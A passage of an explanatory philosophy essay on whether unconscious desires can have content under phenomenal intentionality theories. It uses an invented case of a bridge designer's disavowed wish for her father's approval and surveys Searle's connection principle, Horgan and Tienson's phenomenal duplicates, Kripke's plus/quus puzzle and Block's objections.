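# Phenomenal Intentionality and the Content of Unconscious Desires

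## What unconscious desires are, and why their content is a problem

Unconscious desires are desires that a person has without feeling them or having them in mind. People appeal to them in ordinary life to explain, for example, why a friend keeps choosing the same sort of partner, and they are central to psychoanalytic theory. They also raise a philosophical problem that does not depend on psychoanalysis. A desire is always a desire for something, and some philosophers hold that mental states are about things, in the first instance, because they are conscious. If those philosophers are right, it is unclear how an unconscious desire could be for one thing rather than another, or for anything at all.

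Philosophers call aboutness *intentionality*, a word only loosely connected with intending. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) explains that hopes, beliefs and desires all have intentionality, since anyone who hopes, believes or desires must hope, believe or desire something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives the example of someone who wants a mosquito to buzz off. Her desire is about the mosquito and the possibility of its leaving. A mental state's *content* is what the state is about, together with how the state presents it. The content of a desire fixes its *satisfaction condition*, which is whatever would have to happen to fulfil the desire. Here, the mosquito would have to leave. Fulfilling a desire is different from feeling satisfied, since she may be asleep when the mosquito leaves, or she may put in earplugs and stop caring while it is still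 there.

Two desires can differ in content even when the same event would fulfil both. Suppose Lois Lane, who does not know that Superman is Clark Kent, wants to dine with Superman but has no wish to dine with Clark Kent. Any dinner with Superman is a dinner with Clark Kent, because they are the same man. Yet she lights up when he walks in as Superman and not when he walks in as Clark Kent, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and it would be a mistake to say that she wants to dine with Clark Kent. The philosopher John Searle called the particular way in which a mental state presents its object its *aspectual shape*.

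A mental picture is not enough to determine what a desire is for. In an example of Wittgenstein's, a picture of a man walking up a hill looks just as much like a man walking backwards down it. Someone who wants to climb a hill does not thereby want to back down one, so something more than resemblance has to narrow the desire's content.

According to one family of answers, *phenomenal consciousness*, the felt side of mental life, is responsible for the narrowing. A state is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when one's hand is on a hot grill. Some desires plainly have a felt side, such as thirst on a long walk, while others are unfelt nearly all the time. A woman may want to own a house for ten years but feel the desire for only a few minutes a month.

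### Anna and her father

Anna is an invented example. She is forty-one and designs bridges, as her father did until he retired. She has twice turned down better-paid work in other branches of engineering. She phones her father on the evening after a client accepts one of her designs but seldom otherwise, and she posts him copies of the drawings. If he asks a sharp question and then grunts his agreement, she sleeps well and works easily for weeks. If he changes the subject, she volunteers for another project, usually a harder one. Praise from colleagues means little to her because she thinks they are being kind.

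Anna's sister tells her that she still wants their father's approval. Anna takes the remark seriously but denies it, saying that she stopped minding what he thought when she was at university, that she likes bridges, and that she sends him the drawings because he has little to do. Her denial is sincere, because she has looked for the wish and found no pang or thought of the kind her sister describes. But in this example her sister is right. Anna does want her father's approval, and she arranges her working life around it. An invented case can't show how many real people are like Anna, which is a question for psychologists, but it does make clear what would have to be true of someone who was.

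Anna may instead want reassurance that she is competent, and her father may matter only because he knows bridges and never flatters. Nearly everything she does fits both this description and the sister's. Either desire would lead her to stay in his field, send him drawings, relax when he approves and work harder when he does not. Even her indifference to her colleagues' praise fits both, since they are not her father and she does not trust their judgement.

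The two desires still have different satisfaction conditions. Suppose her father tells an old friend how proud he is of her work, but dies before Anna hears of it. A desire for his approval is fulfilled, but a desire for reassurance is not. Or suppose a designer she respects more than her father looks through her drawings and calls them excellent. She now has her reassurance, but her father has still said nothing. If she went on posting drawings to him as anxiously as before, her sister could claim some support. The first story offers no such evidence, because Anna behaves the same way whichever desire she has.

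It is also not obvious that exactly one of the descriptions must be correct. Anna might have both desires, or there might be no fact that settles the matter. Philosophers ask the same thing about pairs that are much harder to distinguish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016, revised May 2026) uses the classic example: what makes a person's concept a concept of rabbits, and not of undetached rabbit parts? Wherever there is a rabbit there are undetached rabbit parts, so a Martian who knew every physical fact about the Earth might still be unable to tell which concept the person has. Anna's pair is easier because her father's approval and her own reassurance can each occur without the other. An account of content that cannot distinguish those two is unlikely to distinguish the two rabbit concepts.

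### Standing, disavowed and subpersonal

Three quite different things go by the name of unconscious desire.

*Standing* desires persist while one is not thinking of them. *Occurrent* states, such as a craving or a sudden wish to leave the room, are happening now. Bourget (2010) notes in *Consciousness is underived intentionality* that he can believe monkeys like bananas while he is deep asleep with nothing on his mind. In the same way, Anna still wants to keep her flat and see her sister at Christmas while she is asleep, and she would say so at once if asked in the morning. Almost all of anyone's desires are standing ones at any given moment, so a philosopher who denies content to all states that are not conscious denies it to most of the desires people ordinarily say they have.

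*Disavowed* desires, such as Anna's, are those their owner would sincerely deny. Calling her desire *repressed* adds a claim about cause, that something in her keeps it from coming to mind, which the example does not require. The nearest parallel in the philosophical literature concerns belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who claims not to be sexist, and whose passing thoughts on the subject are not sexist, but who behaves in demonstrably sexist ways. It is natural to say that this person has unconscious sexist beliefs. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke used the example to object to the view that having a belief is the same as being prone to the corresponding conscious thought. The same objection applies to the parallel view of desire, because Anna, when asked what she wants, is prone to think the opposite of what is true of her in the example.

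*Subpersonal* states belong to processing systems inside a person, and the person cannot bring them to mind. When Anna reaches for a cup, part of her visual system guides her hand, correcting its path as it goes, and some state in that system fixes where the hand is to end up. This state can be called a goal, but neither honest reflection nor therapy would lead Anna to recognise it as something she wants. Cognitive scientists describe many subpersonal states, in early vision and in the processing of grammar. Most of them are more like beliefs than desires, but the question about their content is the same.

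Many philosophers treat these cases differently, and they can do so consistently. Searle grants content to standing desires but denies it to subpersonal states. Angela Mendelovici, who holds a stricter consciousness-based view, denies it to both. Others grant it to both. Disavowed desires are hard to place in either group. Like a standing desire, Anna's persists for years whatever she is thinking about, but unlike a desire to keep her flat, it does not come to mind when someone asks. It also seems to stay active in the meantime, since it influences her on the afternoon she turns down a job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts the difficult cases for consciousness-based theories into thoughts, standing attitudes, states that depend on the thinker's surroundings, and unconscious occurrent states. Disavowed desires have no heading of their own, so it is easy to assume that whatever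 works for the sleeper's belief about bananas will work for Anna's desire.

### Original, derived and as-if content

Much of the argument depends on where a thing's content comes from, and Searle's three-way division has become standard. Suppose Anna consciously thinks that she is out of milk. Her thought has *original* content (Searle's word was "intrinsic") if it is about milk without getting its content from any other contentful state. She then writes "milk" on a shopping list. The written word has *derived* content, since it is about milk only because English speakers use those marks for that purpose and Anna meant them that way. She may also say that her thermostat wants the room at twenty degrees, but its switch simply closes when the temperature drops. This content is merely *as-if*, because talk of wanting is just a convenient way to describe the thermostat. Daniel Dennett criticised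 the division, and Jafarov (2019) takes up that criticism in a dissertation on Searle.

Derived content is real content. A shopping list, for example, can be accurate or out of date, and a shopper can misread it. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality*, Searle holds that all linguistic meaning is derived in this way and rests on the more basic intentionality of the mind. Bourget argues that some mental states are derived too. He defines a derived representation as one that has its content at least partly in virtue of other intentional states, or of its relations to them. One of his cases is a child who sincerely says "the barrister wasn't nice to daddy" but barely knows what a barrister is. It is plausible that she still believes something about a barrister. If so, her belief gets part of its content from the adults whose word she has borrowed.

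This matters for Anna because "her desire has derived content" and "her desire has as-if content" can sound like the same modest concession, but they mean very different things. If her desire has derived content, her sister has said something true, whereas if it has only as-if content, her sister has found a useful way of talking about a woman who, strictly, wants nothing of the kind. The usefulness of this way of talking doesn't settle which description is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that everybody agrees it can be fruitful to treat the unconscious states in cognitive science as if they represented things, but that there is disagreement about whether they do.

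### Three claims that cannot all be true

The difficulty can now take an exact form. Each of these claims has something going for it:

1. Unconscious desires have content.
2. Only conscious states have content.
3. Unconscious desires are not conscious.

By the first claim, Anna's desire has content. By the second, anything that has content is conscious, so her desire is conscious. By the third, it is not. Any two of the claims, applied to a desire that someone really has, rule out the remaining one. If there were no unconscious desires, all three claims would be true together, because a claim about all unconscious desires is trivially true when there are none.

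The first claim is supported by the way we use unconscious desires to explain things. Anna's sister cites a single desire to explain two refused jobs, a habit of telephoning and a pattern of good and bad weeks. Her explanation works only if the desire is for something in particular, because without content nothing would connect it with the father.

The second claim is the contested one. It goes back at least to Franz Brentano, the nineteenth-century philosopher who made intentionality the mark of the mental. According to *Phenomenal intentionality past and present* (Kriegel, 2013), Brentano also held that everything mental is conscious, so no intentional state could be unconscious. Today the claim belongs to the strictest form of the phenomenal intentionality theory. Most defenders of the theory hold that some states are about things simply because of what it is like to be in them, and that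 all other aboutness depends at least partly on the aboutness of those states. The strictest form holds that all aboutness arises in the first way.

Some opponents of phenomenal intentionality think blindsight refutes it. People with this neurological condition report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet respond to what is there. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment in which subjects looked at two drawings of a house, identical except that one house was on fire in the region they could not consciously see. They insisted that the drawings were the same, but when pressed to say which house they would rather live in, they chose the one that was not burning more often than chance would predict. This is some evidence for content without consciousness, but it bears more on perception than on desire, because anyone would avow a preference for a house that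 is not on fire. The subjects lacked, or said they lacked, only the sight of the fire.

The third claim would be a truism if "conscious" meant the same thing throughout. In everyday speech, an unconscious desire is one its owner does not know about. But the second claim is about felt states, and the argument works only if the third is too. Anna's honest denial is good evidence that she is unaware of wanting her father's approval, but weaker evidence that the desire involves no feeling, unless nobody can have a feeling without noticing it.

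Each claim can therefore be given up, and the second can also be weakened. Those who think that consciousness comes first most often weaken it. They say that only conscious states have *original* content, and that an unconscious desire derives its content from conscious states, either the person's own or those of someone interpreting her. They then have to say which conscious states give Anna's desire its content, since her conscious thoughts on the subject are that she does not want her father's approval.

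Others reject the first claim and say that Anna's desire has no content, or that strictly she has no such desire, so they need another explanation of the telephone calls. A few reject the third, holding that a person may have experiences she is unaware of. They need some reason to believe in a feeling that Anna cannot find when she looks for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody appears to have tried this with standing attitudes, and its defenders apply it to states that are actually occurring.

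The remaining option is to reject the second claim outright. On the rival theories, a state gets its content from its causal links to things in the world or from its role among other states, so an unconscious desire can have content as easily as a conscious one. The difficulty is determining whether Anna wants her father's approval or her own reassurance. The two have gone together for most of her life, and wanting either would lead her to do nearly the same things, so a philosopher who relies on causes and conduct has to find something in them that favours one over the other.

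## Why some philosophers trace all content to consciousness

The claim that only conscious states have content is the strictest of several related views, and the others have quite different implications for Anna. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three versions of the theory. The weak version holds that some states are *phenomenally intentional*, meaning that what it is like to be in them is enough to give them content. The moderate version adds that all other content depends at least partly on the content of these states. The strong version instead adds that there is no other content.

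The word "partly" in the moderate version means that experience might be only some of what gives an unconscious desire its content. Habits, causes or surroundings might supply the rest.

When philosophers speak of "the phenomenal intentionality theory", they usually mean the moderate version, since it is the strongest that most people in the field accept. David Pitt, Katalin Farkas and Angela Mendelovici defend the strong version. Few philosophers dispute the weak version. By the Encyclopedia's definition, even a philosopher who explains experience as a kind of representation holds it, because she agrees that some felt states are about things.

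All three versions are claims only about states that actually exist. A defender can allow that there could have been creatures whose states had content without any experience, just as someone who thinks content in fact rests on causal links can allow for possible minds in which it rests on something else. A real unconscious state with content of its own would therefore be a counterexample, but a coherent story about an angel with beliefs and no experience would not.

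The weak version is compatible with what Anna's sister says, because it makes no claim about unfelt states. On the moderate version, Anna's desire has content only if it is connected to experience in some way, and on the strong version, only if she feels it. An objection to the sister therefore needs an argument for at least the moderate version, and most of the arguments in the literature start from conscious states.

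### Two minds with the same experience

The best-known argument comes from Horgan and Tienson (2002). They reject both parts of what they call *separatism*, the view that pains, itches and colour sensations have a feel but are not about anything, while beliefs and desires are about things but have no feel.

Someone who sees a red pen on a table sees the red as belonging to the pen, and sees the pen as lying some way off in a room with walls and a floor. All of this is part of how the scene looks to her, not an interpretation she adds to a patch of red. Even a pain feels located in the body, which is why an amputee can feel one in a missing foot. Horgan and Tienson conclude that the feel of a sensation is inseparable from its content.

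Horgan and Tienson say the same of conscious thoughts and desires. Thinking that rabbits have tails feels different from wondering whether they do, but on their view the experience of having that content in mind stays the same, while the experience of the attitude changes. They add that this doesn't depend on words. Someone deep in conversation in a workshop may reach into a cabinet for a tool, conscious that it is in there, without saying so to herself.

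After making both claims, they introduce *phenomenal duplicates*, two creatures whose total experience is exactly alike throughout their lives. They assume nothing else about the duplicate, which might live on another planet, or have no body and undergo one long hallucination.

Suppose a man sees a picture hanging crooked. His duplicate has an experience just like his, which is accurate only if there is a picture hanging crooked in front of the duplicate. Both may go on to have the experience of fetching a spirit level, or of passing a hand through what turns out to be a hologram, so the same discoveries would count for or against each experience. The duplicate also accepts what it seems to see. Its acceptance feels like believing and seems to it to have the usual effects, such as reaching up to straighten the frame, and Horgan and Tienson hold that a state with all these features is a belief.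 They then extend the argument to things neither can see. The duplicate wonders whether to cook meatloaf, thinks there is beer in the fridge and hopes that its spouse isn't angry, and these states feel to it exactly as they feel to the man. It now has enough concepts to speculate about things too small or too distant to perceive. So the two have mental states with the same contents at every level, from perception to scientific theory.

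Two people with the same experiences need not be thinking about the same individuals. If Anna had a duplicate on a distant planet, the duplicate's thoughts would be about a different father, and a bodiless duplicate's thoughts would be about nobody. Horgan and Tienson accept this but say that experience still fixes what someone would have to be like for the thoughts to be about him.

Anna's duplicate would share her relief when her father grunts his agreement, and her conscious thought that she stopped minding his opinion at university. Horgan and Tienson's claim about desires doesn't settle whether the duplicate would want his approval, because it covers only conscious desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes more generally that their argument establishes only the weak version. Many states might get their content from experience while others get theirs elsewhere.

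Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, doubt that the argument proves what Horgan and Tienson want, even for conscious states. Even if the same experience always brings the same content, it doesn't follow that the same content always brings the same experience. For all the argument shows, a person whose colour experiences were the reverse of ours might still perceive the same colours, and a *zombie*, a creature that behaves like us but feels nothing, might have every content we have. If so, it is hard to see why the particular feel of an experience should give it its content.

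Horgan and Tienson could add that the same content always brings the same experience. But then experiences would be the same exactly when their contents were, and a philosopher who explains experience by content could accept this and reverse the order of explanation. They would need a separate argument to show that experience explains content. *Phenomenology and Perceptual Content* (2019) also objects that Horgan and Tienson are unclear about which kind of content experience is supposed to determine.

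Another argument concerns what could be enough to give a state content. Suppose that some state in a person's head regularly occurs when cows are near, or regularly causes a certain other state. The Encyclopedia attributes to Laurence BonJour and Mendelovici the view that it is mysterious why this should make the state *about* anything from the person's point of view, whereas nobody can conceive of having a reddish experience without representing red. This favours tracing content to experience, at least for colours. But the unexplained link is only a puzzle for the rival theories, and Horgan and Tienson admit to a puzzle of their own. They call it "a very hard problem indeed" to explain why a state grounded in the brain should, by its very nature, be directed at one thing in particular.

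### Whether thinking has a feel of its own

Every step of the duplicates argument after the crooked picture depends on conscious thoughts having a phenomenal character beyond that of images, inner speech and emotion. Defenders claim that this character is both *proprietary*, meaning that it occurs only in thought, and *individuative*, meaning that thoughts differ in character exactly when they differ in content. If every thought came with a feeling of either understanding or confusion, those feelings might be proprietary, but they would not be individuative, because a thought about rabbits and a thought about rent could come with the same feeling.

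The usual evidence is a pair of cases with the same sounds or images but different meanings. "Visiting relatives can be boring" may be about relatives who come to stay or about going to see them, and Horgan and Tienson expect readers to notice that the two interpretations feel different. Kriegel imagines two languages whose words look and sound alike, so that the same page is a report of a distant war in one and a bedtime story in the other. Sceptics such as Michael Tye and Joseph Levine reply that images and moods account for the contrast. For example, a reader might picture an aunt on the sofa when taking the sentence to be about houseguests, and the motorway when taking it to be about a journey.

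Mendelovici has proposed a case that controls for imagery. A thousand-sided figure and a million-sided figure both look like circles. Suppose a woman mistakenly calls thousand-sided figures "megagons" and thinks "that's a megagon" while looking at one. Someone else, who uses the word correctly, thinks the same words while looking at a million-sided figure. If their experiences still feel different, the difference must come from what they are thinking. But no one can be both people and compare their experiences, and the two sides disagree about whether any difference remains.

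Wilson (2003), in *Intentionality and Phenomenology*, took up Horgan and Tienson's invitation to attend to his own experience. When he thought that George Bush was President, he experienced the sights and sounds of a televised speech. After doodling and walking round the room, he thought the same thing again and found nothing, or at least nothing distinctly to do with Bush. He suggests repeating the exercise with a class of students, whose reports vary wildly.

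If Wilson's second thought merely felt different from his first, his report counts only against the individuative claim, and a defender can reply that several different experiences fix the same content. If the second thought had no feel at all, a conscious thought can have content without any experience to fix it, which is much worse for the theory. Wilson allows that he may have missed his experience or been wrong about which thought he was having. His more modest conclusion, that what people find when they look inward depends partly on what they expect to find, is easier to accept. Such reports, from either side, are therefore weak evidence on their own.

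Bailey and Richards raise the opposite worry, that one experience might go with several contents. A man who believes that dinner will be meatloaf may have an image of a plate of meatloaf. Someone else could have the same image while thinking that soy-loaf is a healthy alternative. If the experience consists only of the image, it does not determine what each of them believes. This objection is more serious than Wilson's, because an experience cannot determine content if the same experience can go with different contents. Defenders must answer that the experience includes more than the image, so the dispute again depends on introspection.

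Pitt's argument relies less on describing one's experience. People normally know at once, without inference, which thought they are having. Anna doesn't work out from her behaviour that she is thinking about a cantilever. Pitt argues that such knowledge is possible only if thoughts differ in how they feel, and if the feel of each is what makes it the thought it is. Levine suggests instead that the mind forms an accurate representation of its own current thought, with no special feeling involved. Pitt replies that this proposal works only if it tacitly assumes the experience he is arguing for. Even if Pitt is right, his argument concerns only thoughts one can identify at once, and Anna can't identify her desire that way.

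Someone can trace all content to consciousness and still doubt that thinking has an experience of its own. Kriegel's *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program* and Alex Byrne's review of the volume it opens both separate this doubt from the question whether experience fixes content. Brian Loar and Adam Pautz in effect limit phenomenal intentionality to the senses. The drawback is that nearly everything else, including most conscious thoughts, must then get its content from sensory experience.

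### What wanting feels like

These debates focus mostly on belief, but the theory also needs an account of conscious desire. If unconscious desires get their content from conscious ones, the conscious ones must have content. The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that desires must have a feel because people can tell a strong desire from a weak one without watching what they do, so they must have some other way to detect how strong a desire is.

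Kriegel has tried to say what the feel of wanting consists in. In *Conative Phenomenology* ("conative" means having to do with desire and will), a short post for a philosophy website, he describes Jimmy, who is offered a piece of cake three weeks before he hopes to look good on a beach. Jimmy wants the cake, hesitates, decides and eats. Kriegel thinks that wanting differs from belief because it presents its object as good. On his view, the cake's seeming good is part of Jimmy's wanting it, so Jimmy needn't also think that cake is good or want the cake to be good. Kriegel (2013) observes in *Understanding conative phenomenology* that a person can believe that going to work would be good without quite wanting to go.

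Jimmy's desire presents eating the cake as provisionally good, since something else might outweigh it, while his decision presents it as good without reservation. In Kriegel's longer paper, a desire instead aims at a good state of affairs, such as a beggar's having a dollar, whereas a decision aims at the right act, such as giving him one. On both accounts, deciding is the basic experience of the will and desire is secondary. Shepherd, in *Kriegel on the Phenomenology of Action*, agrees that the will has experiences that do not reduce to perception or thought, but he treats trying and acting as central. Josh Weisberg, commenting on Kriegel's post, doubted that he experiences much as good when he reaches for one cereal but would have taken another had its box been nearer. Kriegel's preferred answer was that even banal things can seem best, all things considered.

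If Kriegel is right about desire, Anna's consciously wanting something consists partly in its seeming good to her. Seeming good distinguishes wanting from believing, but it is common to all desires, so it cannot explain how one desire differs from another. Her father's approval and her own reassurance would both seem good to her if she wanted them. To distinguish these desires, the theory needs a felt difference in *what* she wants, so it must again appeal to the contested experience of content.

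Kriegel also endorses the French philosopher Paul Ricœur's idea that we understand the involuntary and unconscious side of the will only through the conscious side. This is plausible as a claim about understanding, since someone who had never consciously wanted anything would probably not know what Anna's sister was talking about. But the order in which we come to understand things is weak evidence for the order in which they depend on one another. People learned what water was by drinking it, long before they knew of water vapour, yet vapour doesn't owe its nature to liquid water.

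Wilson gives an example of wanting that seems to involve no feeling. He noticed that he had been squinting at the papers on his desk as the room grew dark. His wish to keep reading had presumably guided the squinting, but he had felt no such wish until he reflected on what he was doing, and it surprised him. Horgan and Tienson could reply that he felt the wish without attending to it, since they hold that experience includes far more than anyone attends to. Wilson asks how anyone could then know what the unattended experience was an experience of.

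### Accuracy, and brains in vats

Charles Siewert's argument starts from less disputed claims. Suppose it looks to someone as if there is an X-shaped figure in front of her. Her experience makes things look a certain way to her. Things either are that way or are not, so she is right or wrong in virtue of having the experience. Nothing can be right or wrong about the world without content, so her experience has content.

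The weak point is the phrase "in virtue of". Perhaps the experience has no content of its own, and only the interpretation she inevitably gives it can be right or wrong. Siewert spends more than twenty pages of his 1998 book trying to rule out every possible source of that interpretation. Brie Gertler objected that experience and content might go together because content brings experience with it, rather than the reverse, and Siewert has replied to her.

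The argument is persuasive for seeing, but it supports only the weak version, and it doesn't carry over easily to desire. A desire can't be accurate or inaccurate, but it can be fulfilled, so the parallel argument would be that how a desire feels determines what would fulfil it. That is believable for thirst, but less so for the restlessness of someone who can't tell whether she wants company or sleep, even though her restlessness may feel distinctive.

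Loar, and later Horgan, Tienson and George Graham, considered an exact physical duplicate of an ordinary woman's brain, kept alive in a vat of fluid and connected to a computer that stimulates it just as her senses stimulate hers. When she thinks that she is lying on a beach with a frappé, the brain in the vat seems to think the same about itself, though falsely. It has never been near a beach or a drink, so its thoughts apparently do not get this content from past dealings with such things. These philosophers infer that the content comes from experience, which the woman and the brain have in common.

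But both also have a brain, so a critic may say that they get their content from the way their brain states cause one another, and that experience contributes nothing. Loar saw this and argued separately against the view that causal relations inside the head are enough. Kriegel mentions a purer case, a disembodied soul, alone in an otherwise empty world, whose inner life feels exactly like ours. If the soul shares our thoughts, only experience is left to explain why. But removing the brain, which makes the example more relevant, also makes it much harder to be confident that the soul does share them.

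Wilson is unconvinced even by the brain-in-a-vat case. Some philosophers and psychologists, including Susan Hurley, Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë, hold that seeing consists partly in actively exploring one's surroundings with a body. Wilson says that anyone who accepts this will find a seeing brain in a vat no easier to conceive than a seeing box of air. He concludes that people's judgments about such cases mostly reflect the theories they already hold. That seems too strong, since many people with no theory find the vat story easy to follow. But the story is unlikely to persuade an opponent who already thinks that content depends on surroundings.

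### Plus and quus

The argument most relevant to unconscious states concerns content determinacy, which is whether there is a fact about exactly which of several similar contents a state has. One example is whether a state is about a rabbit or about undetached rabbit parts. Another, from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein, has the advantage of using numbers.

We can define an operation called *quus* that gives the ordinary sum of two numbers if both are smaller than 57, and gives 5 otherwise. So 20 quus 30 is 50, and 56 quus 56 is 112, just as with plus. But 68 quus 57 is 5, while 68 plus 57 is 125.

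Suppose a girl has so far added only numbers below 57. Every answer she has given is correct for both plus and quus, so we can't tell from her record which of them she means by "+". There are two difficulties with replying that she means plus because she *would* say 125 if someone asked her for 68 + 57. First, she would also make slips. She might say 115 when she is tired, and if she simply means whatever she is disposed to say, then 115 was the right answer for her and she never makes mistakes. Second, her dispositions are finite, since some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. One can define another operation that agrees with plus for every sum she could ever attempt and gives 5 for all the rest, and her dispositions fit this operation as well as they fit plus. Examining her brain doesn't obviously help, because it is finite too.

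Yet she does seem to mean plus. Graham, Horgan and Tienson, and Pitt and others after them, conclude that something other than behaviour, brain wiring and surroundings must make this so, and they propose experience. Horgan and Tienson say it is plainly false, "for phenomenological reasons", that there is no fact about whether someone is thinking of rabbits or of undetached rabbit parts. On their view, what it is like to think about rabbits differs from what it is like to think about collections of rabbit parts. They cite with approval a similar treatment of plus and quus.

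The proposal is more convincing for rabbits than for sums. Attending to a rabbit's parts plausibly feels different from attending to the whole animal, but it is harder to say what feeling the girl has that settles the answer to a sum she has never thought about. Kripke asked, if she had a special headache whenever she thought of the "+" sign, how would the headache help her work out whether to answer 125 or 5? Defenders reply that the experience of meaning plus is nothing like a headache, since it is an experience *of* addition. They may be right, but they are then attributing to the experience the very power that needed explaining. The proposal also depends on there being an experience of thinking, which the sceptics deny.

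Pautz, who is broadly sympathetic to putting consciousness first, raises a different difficulty. Suppose that the physical facts about the girl fix what her experiences are like, as most philosophers of mind believe. According to the defenders, her experiences fix that she means plus. It follows that the physical facts fix that she means plus, which contradicts the argument's starting claim. To keep that claim, defenders must hold that the physical facts do not fix her experiences either. This is *dualism*, the view that consciousness is something over and above the physical world. So this argument for the theory implies dualism, though the theory itself does not.

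Some defenders would accept dualism. Others may prefer to avoid it by weakening the starting claim, saying only that nobody could work out what the girl means from the physical facts, even though those facts fix it. But this gives up the advantage over rival theories. If the physical facts can fix that she means plus by way of experience, even though nobody could work this out from them, then perhaps they can also fix it by way of causes or habits. The defender would need some further reason to think that only experience could play this part.

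The determinacy argument matters most in Anna's case because it covers every fact that does not involve experience. If it succeeds, nothing in her phone calls, her career or her unfelt brain states can make her desire exactly a desire for her father's approval, so the desire has no content unless something conscious supplies it. Searle reached a similar conclusion from the claim that only consciousness can give a state its aspectual shape. But approval and reassurance are easier to tell apart than plus and quus, since a single conversation with another engineer might separate them, while no behaviour could ever separate plus from quus. Someone could therefore grant that the physical facts never settle the finest distinctions and still think that they settle whether Anna wants approval or reassurance.

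## Unconscious desires as dispositions to conscious ones

John Searle accepts that nothing in Anna's conduct, and nothing in her brain as a neuroscientist would describe it, amounts to wanting her father's approval rather than something similar. He also thinks that her sister may be telling the literal truth. He reconciles the two by treating an unconscious desire as a capacity of the brain to cause a conscious one. Behind this lies his *connection principle*, the claim that any unconscious state with content is in principle accessible to consciousness. He argued for it in a 1990 journal article, and again, with few changes, in a book of 1992 (Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*). The 1990 argument has six steps:

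1. Some things really have content, while others merely behave as if they had it, and only the former are mental.
2. Every state that really has content has an aspectual shape.
3. No description of a person's behaviour or neurons, given purely as behaviour or neurons, fully captures an aspectual shape.
4. While a mental state is unconscious, it consists entirely of brain processes.
5. So an unconscious state with content must be one that could be a conscious thought or experience.
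6. What exists in the meantime is a feature of the brain that is able to cause conscious thoughts.

Searle argues that giving up the distinction in step 1 would make everything mental, since we can describe even water as trying to reach the bottom of a hill. The book adds that we speak literally when we say that someone unconsciously hates his father, because otherwise the hatred would explain nothing.

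His example for steps 2 and 3 is a man who wants a glass of water but not a glass of H₂O. Anything he does to get water also gets him H₂O, so his behaviour can't make it the case that he wants one and not the other. He may say yes to "water" and no to "H₂O", but his answers distinguish the two desires only if he means by those words what we mean. A perfect brain scanner wouldn't be enough either, because its operator would still rely on a law connecting patterns of neural firing with desires, and a description of the firing is not a description of the desire.

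Step 4 concerns a man in dreamless sleep who believes that Denver is the capital of Colorado. His belief has an aspectual shape, but the only thing going on in his head is neural activity, which has none. Step 5 removes the apparent contradiction. His brain state counts as a belief about Denver because it can cause a conscious thought about Denver, and that thought has the aspectual shape. Similarly, the poison in a bottle is poison because it can poison someone, even when it isn't doing so. Searle thinks Freud was wrong to picture unconscious states as furniture in a dark attic, which has the same shape whether or not anyone shines a light on it.

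Searle allows that repression or brain damage may prevent the conscious thought from ever occurring, so long as the state is the sort of thing that could cause one. He calls such states "shallow" unconscious, and he denies that there are "deep" unconscious states with content, which would be inaccessible to consciousness even in principle.

Searle calls the content of shallow states "intrinsic", meaning that it is real and doesn't depend on what any observer says. But it is derived by the definitions given earlier, since the sleeper's belief owes its aspectual shape to the conscious thoughts it could cause. Kriegel (2003) reconstructs the argument this way in *Is Intentionality Dependent upon Consciousness?*

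### Anna's desire and Anna's hand

One of Searle's cases is close to Anna's. A hypnotist tells a man to crawl around on the floor after his trance. The man does so and explains that he may have lost his watch there. Searle believes that the man unconsciously intends to obey the hypnotist and that the watch is not his real reason. On Searle's view, the intention at that time is only a brain state that could cause the conscious thought of obeying and the behaviour one would expect of someone with that thought. Likewise, if a boy rebels at school because he unconsciously hates his father, his brain must be able to produce a conscious thought with exactly the aspectual shape of that hatred.

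On this view, Anna's sister is right if Anna's brain is in a state that can make her consciously want her father's approval, and wrong if it can only make her consciously want reassurance. Anna's sincere denial doesn't refute her sister, because something may be keeping the wish from becoming conscious. It also doesn't matter that Anna's phone calls and refused jobs fit both descriptions, because they are only evidence about which conscious wish her brain can produce.

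The account runs into trouble if Anna's brain can produce either of two conscious desires. Suppose that after a month of long talks with her sister, Anna would come to feel that she wants her father to be proud of her. After a month with a therapist who specialises in self-confidence, she would instead feel that she wants to know she is good at her job. Either would strike her as a discovery. Searle allows that people misinterpret their feelings, as when a man in the heat of passion thinks he is in love, so Searle could say that one of Anna's discoveries would be a mistake. But then something other than the wish she ends up feeling has to determine which one is the mistake.

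Anna can consciously want a cup, but if nothing could turn the state that guides her hand to it into a conscious wish, that state has no content, and calling it a goal is a metaphor or an error. Searle compares such talk with the old explanation that plants turn their leaves towards the sun because they want to survive. We now know that a hormone called auxin turns the leaves, and that plants whose leaves turn are more likely to survive. Survival is an effect of the turning, not a goal that explains it. In the same way, a mechanism moves Anna's hand and corrects its path, and people with such mechanisms usually get hold of their cups.

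Searle wants psychologists to give up many explanations on these grounds. In the Ponzo illusion, two horizontal lines of equal length lie between two converging lines, and the upper horizontal line looks longer. The usual explanation is that the visual system unconsciously infers from the convergence that the upper line is farther away, and then that it must be larger to fill as much of the eye's image. Searle replies that no one infers anything, and the brain simply works in such a way that we see the upper line as farther away and larger. Much of the opposition to his principle came from people who thought explanations that appeal to unconscious inference were succeeding.

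### Blocked desires and unconscious rules

Searle himself raises one difficulty. He imagines that, with a perfect science of the brain, we discover a configuration that people have if and only if they want water. We then find a group of people who have this configuration and go looking for water, but who can't become conscious of wanting it. They aren't ill, since their brains are built that way. They seem to have an unconscious desire that could not be conscious.

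Searle answers that they do want water and that their desire is accessible in principle. The scientists could identify the configuration as a desire for water only because it causes a conscious desire in everyone else. It can therefore cause one, but something prevents it from doing so in this group.

Ned Block (1990), in *Consciousness and accessibility*, calls the blocked group the Less Conscious People and invents a further group, the More Conscious People, who stand to us as we stand to the Less Conscious People. In some dialects of English, speakers pronounce the "g" in "finger" but not in "singer". Their practice fits a rule on which the "g" is silent in "-nger" words that come from a verb ending in "-ng" and pronounced in all others. Few speakers could state the rule, but they don't seem to be working from a memorised list. If they are told that "to bling" is to look under tables,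 they will call someone who does it a "blinger", without pronouncing the "g". Block admits that this is weak evidence that a rule inside them governs their speech, but he needs only the possibility that one does.

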